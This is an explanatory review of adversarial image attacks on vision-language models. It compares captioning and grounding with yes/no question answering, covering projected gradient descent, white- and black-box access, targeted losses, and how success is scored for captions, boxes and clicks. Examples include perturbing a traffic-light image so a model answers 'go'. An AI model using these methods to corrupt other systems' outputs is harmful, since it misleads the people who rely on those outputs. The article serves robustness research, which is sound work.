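# Adversarial vulnerability of visual grounding and captioning compared with closed-set question answering

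## What makes a vision-language task open-ended, and what is an adversarial image?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. A single model can answer a question about a photograph, describe the photograph in a sentence, or give the coordinates of an object in it. An adversarial image is one that someone has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model's output wrong.

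The idea of an adversarial image comes from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, an article for developers, traces it to a 2014 paper in which a classifier labeled all the altered photographs "ostrich". Vision-language models process images with similar components and share this weakness, but they can also produce captions or coordinates, which are not chosen from a fixed list. It is an open question whether this makes such outputs easier to corrupt than a yes-or-no answer.

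### One photograph, four requests

Suppose a user sends a model a photograph of a red cup, a plate and a newspaper on a kitchen table. If the user asks "Is there a cup on the table?", a good reply is "yes". If the user asks "What is next to the plate?", a good reply is "a red cup". For "Describe this image", a good reply is "A red cup and a plate stand on a table beside a newspaper", and for "Where is the red cup?", it is four numbers that mark out a box around the cup.

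For all four requests, a vision encoder first cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers called a patch token. Many encoders add one more vector, the class token, to summarize the whole image. ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels. After fine-tuning, it works on images of 384 by 384 pixels, which gives 576 patch tokens and one class token.

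A small network called the projection layer then converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), this network has two layers. The newer Qwen3-VL also uses two, but they merge each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It also feeds vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

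The language model then receives the image vectors and the user's words as one sequence. It writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, describes under the usual name of autoregressive generation. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, greedy decoding, it takes the token with the highest score, adds it to its own input, and computes again. For an image $x$ and a request $q$, the probability of a whole reply is a product over the steps:

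$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The four requests differ only at this point. The yes/no question takes one step to answer. The caption takes a dozen or more, and each word depends on the words before it.

The model answers the location request through the same loop, because it writes the coordinates as text. A sample question in *OCRBench v2* (2025), a test of reading text in images, asks for the region that contains the word "COMNAM" and gives the answer as [126,537,248,624]. The first two numbers give the top-left corner and the last two the bottom-right, on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, so the word starts 12.6% of the way across the image and 53.7% of the way down.

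The digits alone don't determine that scale. Qwen3-VL uses 0 to 1000, unlike its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. *Think Before You Locate* (2026), a study of locating things in medical images, scored the same answers from Qwen3.5 models twice, once as pixels and once on the 0–1000 scale, because a near-zero score might come from mismatched units rather than a failure to find the object. A reply may also contain no box at all. In one run of the smallest model, the scoring program could read a box in only 6,368 of 9,630 replies.

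### How closed is "closed-set"?

Older papers use "open-ended" in a way that misleads modern readers. When Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the task of visual question answering in *VQA*, they offered an "open-ended" version and a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. But their own model for the open-ended version was a classifier that chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given. The systems that Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tested in *Making the V in VQA Matter* chose from lists of 1,000 or 3,000 answers. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) says that the candidate set stands for every possible answer but in practice holds the most frequent ones from training. A common version of the list, also used in *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022), keeps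 the 3,128 answers that occur at least nine times. So an early paper about attacks on "open-ended" question answering may well describe attacks on a classifier with about 3,000 classes.

ALBEF generates its answer token by token, as in an open-ended task, but Li and colleagues restrict it to 3,192 candidate answers at test time to keep the comparison with classifiers fair. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), which attacks ALBEF, also restricts it, to a list of 3,128 answers, though the model's full vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested ALBEF both ways, first ranking the listed answers by likelihood and then letting the model generate answers without restriction. Since the same trained model can be tested either way, whether the task counts as closed depends on the test procedure.

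Visual grounding, the task of locating the part of an image that a phrase refers to, has also been treated as a closed-set task. With ALBEF, Li and colleagues computed a heatmap of the regions that mattered for the phrase and used it to rank boxes that a separate detector had already proposed. The method therefore selects from a list of boxes instead of generating coordinates.

In current models, often only the prompt restricts the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model answers a question about the colour of a man's shirt with a full sentence, but replies "Yellow" when the prompt adds "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." For multiple-choice questions, they ask for the option's letter. Neither instruction removes any tokens from the vocabulary, so the model could still reply with anything. It gives a short answer only because training has made short answers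 likely after such a prompt.

These short free answers lie between closed and open. In the original VQA data, 89.32% of answers were one word long and 38.37% of questions had a yes/no answer, so the expected answers form a small set. Yet a question often has more than one right answer. Agrawal and colleagues found an average of 2.70 different answers per question among ten people, and *VQA Therapy* (2023) reports more than one valid answer for around 36% of questions in VQAv2 and in VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people. Because "policeman" and "police officer" count as two answers in that figure, it is an upper bound on real disagreement.

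The number of possible outputs is a rough guide to how open-ended a task is. A scale from 0 to 1000 has 1,001 values, so two coordinates can specify about a million points. Four coordinates have about a trillion combinations. About a quarter of these are valid boxes, with the left edge left of the right edge and the top above the bottom.

| Output | Number of possible outputs |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 |
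| Multiple choice in the original VQA test | 18 |
| Stored answer list | 1,000 to about 3,200 |
| Click point on a 0–1000 scale | about 1 million |
| Box on a 0–1000 scale | about 250 billion |
| Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,522 | about 7 × 10⁴⁴ |

This table shows how much choice an attacker has. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, whereas an attacker targeting a caption can try to make the model omit a cup, invent a dog or output a web address. The table does not rank the tasks by vulnerability, because most strings of ten tokens are gibberish, many different captions of one photograph are correct, and a box that is off by three units is for most purposes the same box.

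### What counts as an adversarial image

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) writes the altered input as $x+\delta$, the original image plus a perturbation, and requires the perturbation to be small by some measure. For images, this is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the perturbation budget ε limits how far each can move. At ε = 16/255, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A larger budget makes attacks easier, so success rates at different budgets are not directly comparable.

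For an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign or a banner advertisement in a screenshot, a more suitable measure limits the number of changed pixels but allows any colour for each. NVIDIA built such a patch and found that it works only with near pixel-perfect placement, unless the attacker trains it under shifts, rotations and changes of light.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose. On a yes/no question, these goals are the same as long as the model answers only yes or no, because there is only one wrong answer. In captioning, the targeted goal is much stricter, because the model must produce a specific sentence rather than any inaccurate description.

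Both goals fit one mathematical form. Let $f$ be the model and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a reference $y$. In an untargeted attack $y$ is the correct output, and the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,q),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any pixel value. In a targeted attack $y$ is the output that the attacker wants, and the attacker minimises $L$. The choice of $L$ is simple for a class label and much less simple for a sentence or a box.

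### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards to the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss. Then the attacker moves every value by the same small step in the helpful direction. If a value has drifted outside the budget, the attacker clips it back to the nearest allowed value, and this clipping is the "projection". Then the cycle starts again from the new image. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, one step is

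$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result. Wang and colleagues call the formula by an older name, I-FGSM; projected gradient descent commonly adds a random starting point. A targeted attack replaces the plus with a minus. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses ε = 16/255 and α = 1.6/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which gives some sense of how much more work it takes to produce a chosen output.

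NVIDIA demonstrates the procedure on PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model. The image is a red traffic light, the prompt is "should I stop or go?", and the attack changes the model's reply from "stop" to "go". The loss is the difference between the logits of the tokens "go" and "stop". At step 4 of 20, "stop" still has the higher logit, 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8, "go" is ahead, 13.3 to 9.1, and at the end the logits are 13.7 for "go" and 5.6 for "stop".

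The article then changes the target from "go" to "eject", and the same procedure produces "eject". The application's designer expected one of two answers, but the attacker could treat the model as a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary. This example is about as easy as such an attack gets, because the whole reply is one token long.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs all the model's weights to compute that gradient from the reply back to the pixels. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. Jain and colleagues treat white-box results as a worst case.

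An encoder-only attack, one form of what the survey calls gray-box, requires access only to the vision encoder. The attacker alters the image so that the encoder's vectors move away from their original values or towards those of another image, and the language model then receives the altered vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes LLaVA's training as leaving its encoder, the publicly available CLIP, frozen, so anyone can download the exact encoder LLaVA uses. Qwen3-VL is harder to attack this way without its weights. The Qwen team further trained the public SigLIP-2 encoder, so the public copy only approximates the one in the model.

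In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. They can query the model many times and learn from its replies, or build the adversarial image on a different, open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target model too. Wang and colleagues used the basic formula above to make adversarial images on one classifier, ResNet-50. The images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, the kind of network most vision-language models use as an encoder, only 7.5% of the time. A method designed for transfer raised the vision transformer's rate to 46.3%. A black-box attack may therefore fail because the attack is weak rather than because the model is strong.

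### The test sets

Six sets of images and questions carry most of the evidence on how attacks affect different kinds of output.

- **VQAv2** has about 1.1 million pairs of an image and a question, with short free answers.
- **TextVQA** asks about text that appears in the image, such as a sign or a label.
- **POPE** asks yes/no questions about whether an object is present; its "adversarial" subset contains misleading questions, not altered images.
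- **COCO captions** gives five one-sentence human descriptions for each photograph.
- **The RefCOCO family** (RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg) pairs a phrase with the box around one object, a format known as referring expression comprehension.
- **ScreenSpot-v2** pairs a screenshot with a short instruction, and the model has to give the place to click.

In the original VQA dataset, answering "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, without looking at the image. For VQAv2, Goyal and colleagues therefore collected a second, similar photograph with a different answer for most questions. A model that ignores the image cannot get both right. Changing the image also cannot fool such a model, so a test that rewards guessing will tend to make models look more robust to attacks than they are.

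All of these sets except TextVQA and ScreenSpot-v2 draw on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so researchers can test question answering, captioning and grounding on the same altered image. Experiments often cover only two of the three tasks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports white-box attacks on LLaVA for COCO captions and VQAv2. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2 and RefCOCO data, and the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on the whole RefCOCO family, so these models' accuracy on those sets before an attack is probably higher than it would be on unfamiliar material.

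## How is attack success measured for answers, captions and boxes?

Measuring an attack's success requires a rule for when an output counts as wrong. The rule is nearly automatic for yes/no answers, but captions and boxes can be partly wrong, so researchers have to choose how much error counts, and their choices differ between papers. Two attacks with the same reported success rate can therefore have degraded the outputs by very different amounts.

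### Short answers

The simplest rule is exact match. A reply scores 1 if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This works well for "yes", "no" and option letters, but less well for short free-form questions that may have several right answers.

The VQA datasets soften the rule by collecting ten human answers per question. Under the scoring rule of Agrawal and colleagues, an answer $a$ earns

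$$\mathrm{acc}(a)=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who answered } a}{3},\;1\right)$$

The official scoring program averages this score over every group of nine people, so an answer that matches one, two, three or four people's answers scores 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1. Suppose six people call the cup "red", two say "maroon" and two say "dark red". An attack that changes the model's answer from "red" to "maroon" lowers the model's score from 1 to 0.6, though few people would say the attack fooled it. Over thousands of questions, such changes make an attack look somewhat more effective than it is.

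The scoring rule also affects how attacks are designed. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which trains a more resistant vision encoder, tests it by attacking the five most frequent human answers to each question, stopping only when the question's score reaches 0. It also uses attacks meant to make the model reply "Maybe" or "Word". Both are poor answers to most questions and normally score 0. An attack that makes the model reply "Maybe" therefore counts as much as one that changes "yes" to "no".

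Once every answer has a score, a paper can report the drop in average accuracy or an attack success rate. The success rate is usually the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the attack turns 25 of those answers wrong but happens to correct 5 of the other 40. Accuracy falls 20 points, from 60% to 40%, while the success rate is 25 out of 60, or 42%.

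An attack success rate can mislead if it counts questions the model already got wrong. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define success on TextVQA as turning a correct answer on the clean image into a wrong one. Yet they also report success rates for clean images, 88.8% for the model BLIP-2 and 8.0% for Kimi-VL. An unaltered image can't turn that many right answers into wrong ones, so these figures look like plain error rates. Under their attack, the figures are 93.6% for BLIP-2 and 56.2% for Kimi-VL, which makes BLIP-2 look much weaker. But if these are error rates, BLIP-2 was already failing on most of the questions, and the attack added under 5 points to its errors, compared with 48 points for Kimi-VL.

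### Captions: counting shared words

The usual caption score, CIDEr, compares the model's caption $c$ with $m$ human captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$ of the same image. It counts all sequences of one to four words, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, and measures how closely the weighted counts line up:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

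Here $g_n$ is the list of weighted counts for sequences of $n$ words. Papers use a rescaled version of CIDEr that can exceed 100, and they measure an untargeted attack by how much it lowers the average score.

CIDEr depends only on wording, so it can misjudge whether an attack succeeded. The human caption for the photograph of the kitchen table is "A red cup and a plate stand on a table beside a newspaper". If the model writes "The morning paper lies by a crimson mug and a dish" after an attack, the description is still good, but it shares only the words "a" and "and" and the pair "and a" with the human caption, and these carry almost no weight. CIDEr would fall almost to zero, and the attack would count as a success. If the model instead writes "A red dog and a plate stand on a table beside a newspaper", the caption mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, but it keeps 12 of the 13 words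 and 10 of the 12 two-word sequences, so it scores far better than the harmless paraphrase.

Having several human captions per image helps because together they cover more of the likely wordings. The size of the fall in CIDEr also matters. *Robust CLIP* runs a 100-step attack against each of an image's five human captions, and stops attacking the image once its CIDEr is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, another caption dataset. Both thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's scores on clean images. Rewording alone would probably rarely cause such a large fall. A fall of 5 or 10 points is harder to interpret, particularly because an attacker who keeps the image with the lowest CIDEr will also keep some images whose captions were only reworded.

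### Captions: looking for the target phrase

In a targeted attack, the researcher can check whether the caption contains the attacker's target phrase. This check is easy and rarely ambiguous, but it doesn't measure other damage to the caption. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) ran a targeted attack at ε = 4/255 on LLaVA with three encoders hardened against attacks. The target phrase never appeared with any of them, but the quality of their captions under attack still differed, with CIDEr scores of 84.7, 75.3 and 64.4. In one example, the second-best encoder's caption left out a mask and the colour of a hospital bed.

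A target phrase can also appear in a model's output without an attack, as when the target is "dog" and the photograph has a dog in the background. To avoid counting such cases as successes, *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) left out images whose clean caption already mentioned the target object. This filter and a similar one for questions reduced the 300 images to 214.

### Captions: similarity between embeddings

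Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave targeted attacks a softer measure, and many later papers use it. (The paper is better known as AttackVLM.) CLIP, the source of LLaVA's image encoder, also has a text encoder, $g$, which turns a sentence into a vector, its embedding. The score is the similarity between the vector of the model's reply $\hat y$ and that of the attacker's sentence $y_{\text{tar}}$. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes it as a cosine:

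$$s=\frac{g(\hat y)\cdot g(y_{\text{tar}})}{\|g(\hat y)\|\,\|g(y_{\text{tar}})\|}$$

This largely solves the paraphrase problem, since "crimson mug" and "red cup" should get similar vectors. But the scores are hard to interpret, because short English descriptions of even unrelated pictures aren't very far apart in CLIP's space. Zhao and colleagues paired each clean photograph with a randomly chosen caption of some other picture as the target. With no attack, average scores ranged from 0.388 for LLaVA to 0.461 for Img2Prompt. One of the attacks raised LLaVA's score only to 0.400, so it had almost no effect.

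*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports this score alongside success rates assigned by GPT-4, and the two can differ widely. One attack on the model UniDiffuser reached a similarity of 0.526 and hit the target 18% of the time. Another, on MiniGPT-4, reached 0.546 and hit the target 72% of the time. Most of this difference is explained by the clean scores, measured before the attack, which were 0.422 for UniDiffuser and 0.315 for MiniGPT-4. Similarity therefore rose more than twice as much on MiniGPT-4. The score under attack is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't also report the clean score.

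There are two further reasons for caution. The strongest attack in the AttackVLM paper queries the model repeatedly and adjusts the image to raise this similarity, so it could score well partly through odd wording that happens to suit CLIP. Zhao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like a bag of words. If so, "a man chases a dog" and "a dog chases a man" would score about the same.

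Papers also use the name "CLIP score" for two other quantities, both of which fall when an attack works. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) compares the caption with the original image instead of a target sentence. *I See Dead People* (2023) compares the captions before and after the attack, and found that larger perturbations did not steadily lower the similarity. The paper suggests that visible damage makes models more cautious, though a noisy measure would produce the same pattern. *MAA* (2025), which also compares replies with each other, notes that a large model may give different answers to the same image, so part of the distance between two captions may be unrelated to the attack. For reference, it reports the similarity of randomly shuffled pairs.

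The score that compares a caption with its image changes very little even when an attack does a lot of damage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA, the average score fell by about 6%, from 0.315 on clean images to 0.297 under the strongest attack. A language model that checked the same captions rejected 55.4% of them.

### Captions: a language model as judge

Checking captions with a language model is now common because it is the only automatic method here that directly tests whether the caption is true of the picture. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the judge is a different model from the one under attack. It receives the caption and the clean image, and answers yes or no. It never receives the altered image, so the perturbation cannot mislead it. The success rate is the share of captions for which the judge answers "no".

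Whether an attack on a caption counts as a success depends heavily on the wording of the question used to judge it. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the text can reasonably describe the image "even if it does not cover all objects or details". Under this rule, "A plate on a table" is an acceptable caption for the kitchen photograph even though it omits the cup, so the attack does not count as a success. If the same attack also changed the answer to "Is there a cup on the table?" from "yes" to "no", it would count as a success on that closed question.

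The success rate also depends on which goal is measured. *SGHA-Attack* uses GPT-4 to measure how often replies no longer fit the image and how often they match the target. For an older attack on LLaVA-NeXT, 60.3% of replies no longer fit the image and 10.6% matched the target. Either number could appear in a summary as "the attack success rate".

A judge that wrongly rejects some good captions will count some attacks as successful even when they had no effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their judge rejects captions of clean images, and one of their results suggests that this rate would be useful. A method borrowed from attacks on classifiers left the similarity between caption and image almost unchanged (0.3153, against 0.3151 for clean images), yet the judge rejected 17.6% of the captions. These rejections might reflect real errors that the similarity score doesn't detect,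 or mistakes by the judge.

Two studies from 2026 examine how reliable such judges are, but both compare judges only with other judges. Zhang and colleagues gave 100 examples to four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 84% to 98% of the examples, and all four agreed on 82. The study makes no claim about the judges' accuracy against human ratings. Judges can agree on a wrong answer, so these figures don't limit how many errors they might share.

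Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini score the same 60 captions and 60 answers, half from clean images and half from attacked ones. The two judges agreed on 93% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.815. They agreed much less on captions, which they scored from 0 to 30. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two judges give identical scores, was 0.301, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.120 to 0.443. GPT-4 also scored captions 3.3 points higher on average. That is 11% of the scale, so if one paper uses GPT-4 and another uses GPT-4o-mini, a gap of this size between their caption results could come entirely from the choice of judge.

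The samples are small, and a graded score is harder to reproduce than a yes or no, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found better agreement. Hu and colleagues have not finished their comparison with human ratings, and they treat judge-based differences in captions as secondary evidence, which seems right. Comparing tasks is difficult because the judge is least reproducible on captioning, which depends on it most.

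### Boxes and clicks

For a box, the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU). It is the area that the predicted box $B$ and the correct box $B^*$ have in common, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B,B^*)=\frac{|B\cap B^*|}{|B\cup B^*|}$$

A prediction normally counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and an attack shifts the prediction 30 pixels sideways. The boxes overlap by 70 × 100 = 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54 and the prediction still counts as correct. If the attack shifts the prediction 35 pixels, the overlap is 6,500 out of 13,500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.48 and the attack succeeds.

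A click on a screen, by contrast, counts as correct only if the point lies inside the region of the right button or field. The table applies both rules to the same shifts, assuming the model clicks the centre of the box it would have drawn.

| Sideways shift | IoU | Box | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.82 | correct | correct |
| 30 pixels | 0.54 | correct | correct |
| 35 pixels | 0.48 | wrong | correct |
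| 60 pixels | 0.25 | wrong | wrong |

An attack that shifts every prediction by 35 pixels therefore makes the boxes fail while the clicks still count as correct, although the model's error is the same in both cases. A box fails once it has moved sideways by more than a third of its width, so the limit is 10 pixels for an object 30 pixels wide and 200 pixels for one 600 pixels wide. If the shift is diagonal, the 100-pixel box fails once it has moved just 19 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

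Accuracy depends only on whether a box passes the threshold, not on how large the error is, so a box 35 pixels off counts as the same failure as one on the wrong side of the picture. Also reporting the average IoU helps, but it doesn't show what kind of wrong box the attack produced. Similarly, a click on empty background counts the same as a click on "Delete".

For a targeted attack, the researcher instead computes the IoU with the attacker's box, or checks whether the click lies inside the attacker's region. The attacker's box should be well away from the correct one, or the same prediction can match both. For example, if the attacker's box is the correct 100-pixel-wide box moved 40 pixels to the right, a prediction moved 20 pixels to the right has an IoU of 0.67 with each, so it counts as both a correct prediction and a successful attack.

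### Replies without a usable answer

A scoring program sometimes finds no box in a reply, as happened with a third of the replies in one run of *Think Before You Locate*. The researcher can count these replies as wrong or leave them out.

How unreadable replies are scored can decide whether an attack appears to work. For example, a model might locate 80 of 100 objects correctly before an attack. The attack then makes half of its replies ramble without giving coordinates and leaves the other 50 unchanged, 40 of them correct. If the unreadable replies count as wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. If they are left out, accuracy is 40 out of 50, still 80%, and the attack appears to have had no effect.

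For an untargeted attack, it makes more sense to count replies without a readable box as wrong, because the user asked for a location and didn't get one. For a targeted attack, such a reply means the attacker failed. The number of unreadable replies is still useful to know, since a better prompt or a more forgiving program may recover some of the answers, while neither will fix a box in the wrong place. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem when the model writes a sentence instead of a letter. Captions don't have this problem, because any string of words can be scored as a caption.

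### Why percentage drops do not compare across tasks

With this many rules, it is tempting to turn everything into percentages and compare those. Even within one paper this can mislead. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measure a defence by the relative change in attack success rate (ASR):

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}\times 100\%$$

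For grounding at ε = 2/255, the reported average relative improvement is 93%. But only about 8% of attacks succeeded without the defence, so it prevented about 7 successes per 100 attempts. In one retrieval test, where the model has to find the image that matches a caption, the defence reduced the success rate from 86.4% to 28.4%. This prevented 58 successes per 100 attempts, though the relative improvement was only 67%.

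Drops in accuracy are also hard to compare across tasks because tasks differ in how much a model can score without using the image. Guessing scores about 50% on balanced yes/no questions and about 6% on questions with 18 options, while a guessed box is rarely correct. An attack can remove only the part of the score that came from the image, which may be small on a yes/no test.

One correction, proposed here rather than taken from a published source, is to divide by that part. The blind baseline is the score that the same model gets on the same questions without the image. Then

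$$\text{share of visual benefit lost}=\frac{\text{clean}-\text{attacked}}{\text{clean}-\text{blind}}$$

Suppose a model scores 75 on a set of questions, 40 under attack, and 40 without the image. Under attack it does no better than without the image, so the share of visual benefit lost is 35/35, or 100%. The usual way of reporting this, as a drop of 35 points or 47%, wrongly suggests that the model kept about half of its ability. If a grounding score also falls from 75 to 40, but the score without the image is 5, the drop is again 47%, while the share of visual benefit lost is 35/70, or 50%.

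The share can exceed 100%. If the attack had pushed the first model to 20, the result would be 55/35, or 157%, which means the picture was leading the model to wrong answers. The measure becomes unstable when the clean score is close to the blind score. On the old VQA questions beginning "Do you see a", where "yes" was right 87% of the time, a model with a clean score of 90 would have only 3 points of visual benefit, so losing one point would count as losing a third of that benefit. The blind score also depends on whether researchers remove the image, replace it with a grey square or swap in another photograph, so they should specify which they did.

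Correcting for the baseline also does not make the rules equally strict. A box that is 35 pixels off still fails, and a caption that omits the cup may still pass.

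## Why do attacks built for a fixed answer list fit free text badly?

With a fixed answer list, lowering the score of the right answer makes a wrong one more likely, but with free text it may only make another right answer more likely. The attacker must also account for many words instead of one, and each word depends on the words before it. Both problems concern the loss, the number that projected gradient descent raises or lowers.

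### The closed case

In the stop-or-go test, NVIDIA needed only the difference between two logits. If "stop" and "go" were the only possible replies, the probability of "go" would have risen from 21% at step 4 to over 99.9% at step 20.

An untargeted attack on a yes/no question is just as simple, because any probability that "yes" loses goes to "no". A stored list of 3,000 answers contains some near-synonyms, but nearly all the other entries are wrong for any given question.

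### Paraphrases absorb the lost probability

Suppose a model could write only four captions for the photograph of the kitchen table, three of them true. The attacker compares two altered images using the standard untargeted loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to one reference caption. The numbers are invented.

| Caption | Original | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red cup on a table (reference) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
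| A red mug on a table | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| A cup beside a newspaper | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.06 |
| A red dog on a table | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.62 |
| **Loss** | 0.69 | 3.00 | 1.61 |

Image A has the higher loss, so the attacker would keep it. But the model most likely writes "A red mug on a table" for image A, which is true, and something about a dog for image B. The loss ranks the images in the wrong order because it depends on only one of the three true captions.

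This example assumes a perturbation that affects little more than the choice of words. Real captions with the same meaning rely on the same parts of the image, so a perturbation that hides the cup makes both "cup" and "mug" less likely. Using more reference captions also helps the attacker. *Robust CLIP*, which attacks each of an image's five human captions, found its combination of attacks decisively stronger than the single attack Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023. The combination also differs in numerical precision and other ways, so the extra references may explain only part of the gain.

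Ideally, the loss would cover every true caption, but nobody can list them all. Summing over many captions is feasible only when the set has a simple structure, and the set of all true descriptions of a photograph does not. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) worked with a simpler set by fixing the words at some positions of a caption and leaving the others free. The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over all the ways to fill the gaps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and four gaps, there are 10¹⁶ ways. Xu and colleagues kept only the three most likely words for each gap, which leaves 81.

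### A low loss can hide a failed attack

For a targeted attack on text, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the target $y^*$, added up over its tokens:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p\big(y^*_t\mid x+\delta,\,q,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}\big)$$

With teacher forcing, the model receives the target's earlier tokens at each position, whether or not it would have written them itself. This lets the attacker compute every position in one pass, but when the model writes freely, it continues from its own earlier tokens.

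Suppose the target is "Two dogs sleep on a table", and count each word as one token. With one altered image, the model gives "Two" a probability of 10% and "A" 90%, and after "Two" it gives each remaining target word 99%. With another, it gives every target word 68%. The average loss per word is about 0.39 in both cases. The second image makes the model write the whole target. With the first, the model begins with "A" and may continue with "red cup", so the high probabilities it would give the words after "Two" don't affect the output.

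Under greedy decoding, the attack is certain to succeed if the target token has the highest score at every position under teacher forcing. The model then generates the first target token, so it predicts the second from the same prefix as in teacher forcing, and so on to the end. An attacker therefore learns more from the weakest position than from the average.

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, looked for this gap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 COCO photographs, ε = 16/255 and the target "A coconut." They first optimized each image without a prompt, then again with the captioning prompt and teacher forcing. The first stage reached a low loss on 47 images, and the model's free caption mentioned a coconut for all but 9 of these. The loss stayed high on the remaining 153 images, so most of the attack's failures were failures of optimization. The nine are only an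 approximate count of the gap, because the paper sorted the images by their first-stage loss, which was measured without a prompt.

Another of the paper's findings looks like a measurement fault, because the word "coconut" reportedly ranked exactly 3,488th in the vocabulary to follow "A" for all 200 images, altered or not, although the model wrote the word for 38 of them. Arokiaraj and colleagues credit Bailey and colleagues (2024) with first observing the gap, on LLaVA-13B, where it grew with the length of the target.

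### Show-and-Fool

Researchers were already designing losses for captions in 2017, when *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) introduced the Show-and-Fool attack. Its main target was Show-and-Tell, a captioning model that encodes the image with a convolutional network, Inception-v3, and generates the caption with a recurrent network. Show-and-Tell is older than today's vision-language models, but it also generates text one word at a time.

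Chen and colleagues objected to treating each caption as a class. There would be more classes than training images, and two captions with the same meaning would count as different classes. For an exact target caption $S$, they proposed this loss instead:

$$\sum_{t}\max\Big\{-\kappa,\;\max_{k\neq S_t} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. Each term is again the stop-or-go difference, with the strongest rival word replacing "stop". Once the target word leads by the margin, its term stays constant, and the optimization concentrates on the words that have not reached that margin.

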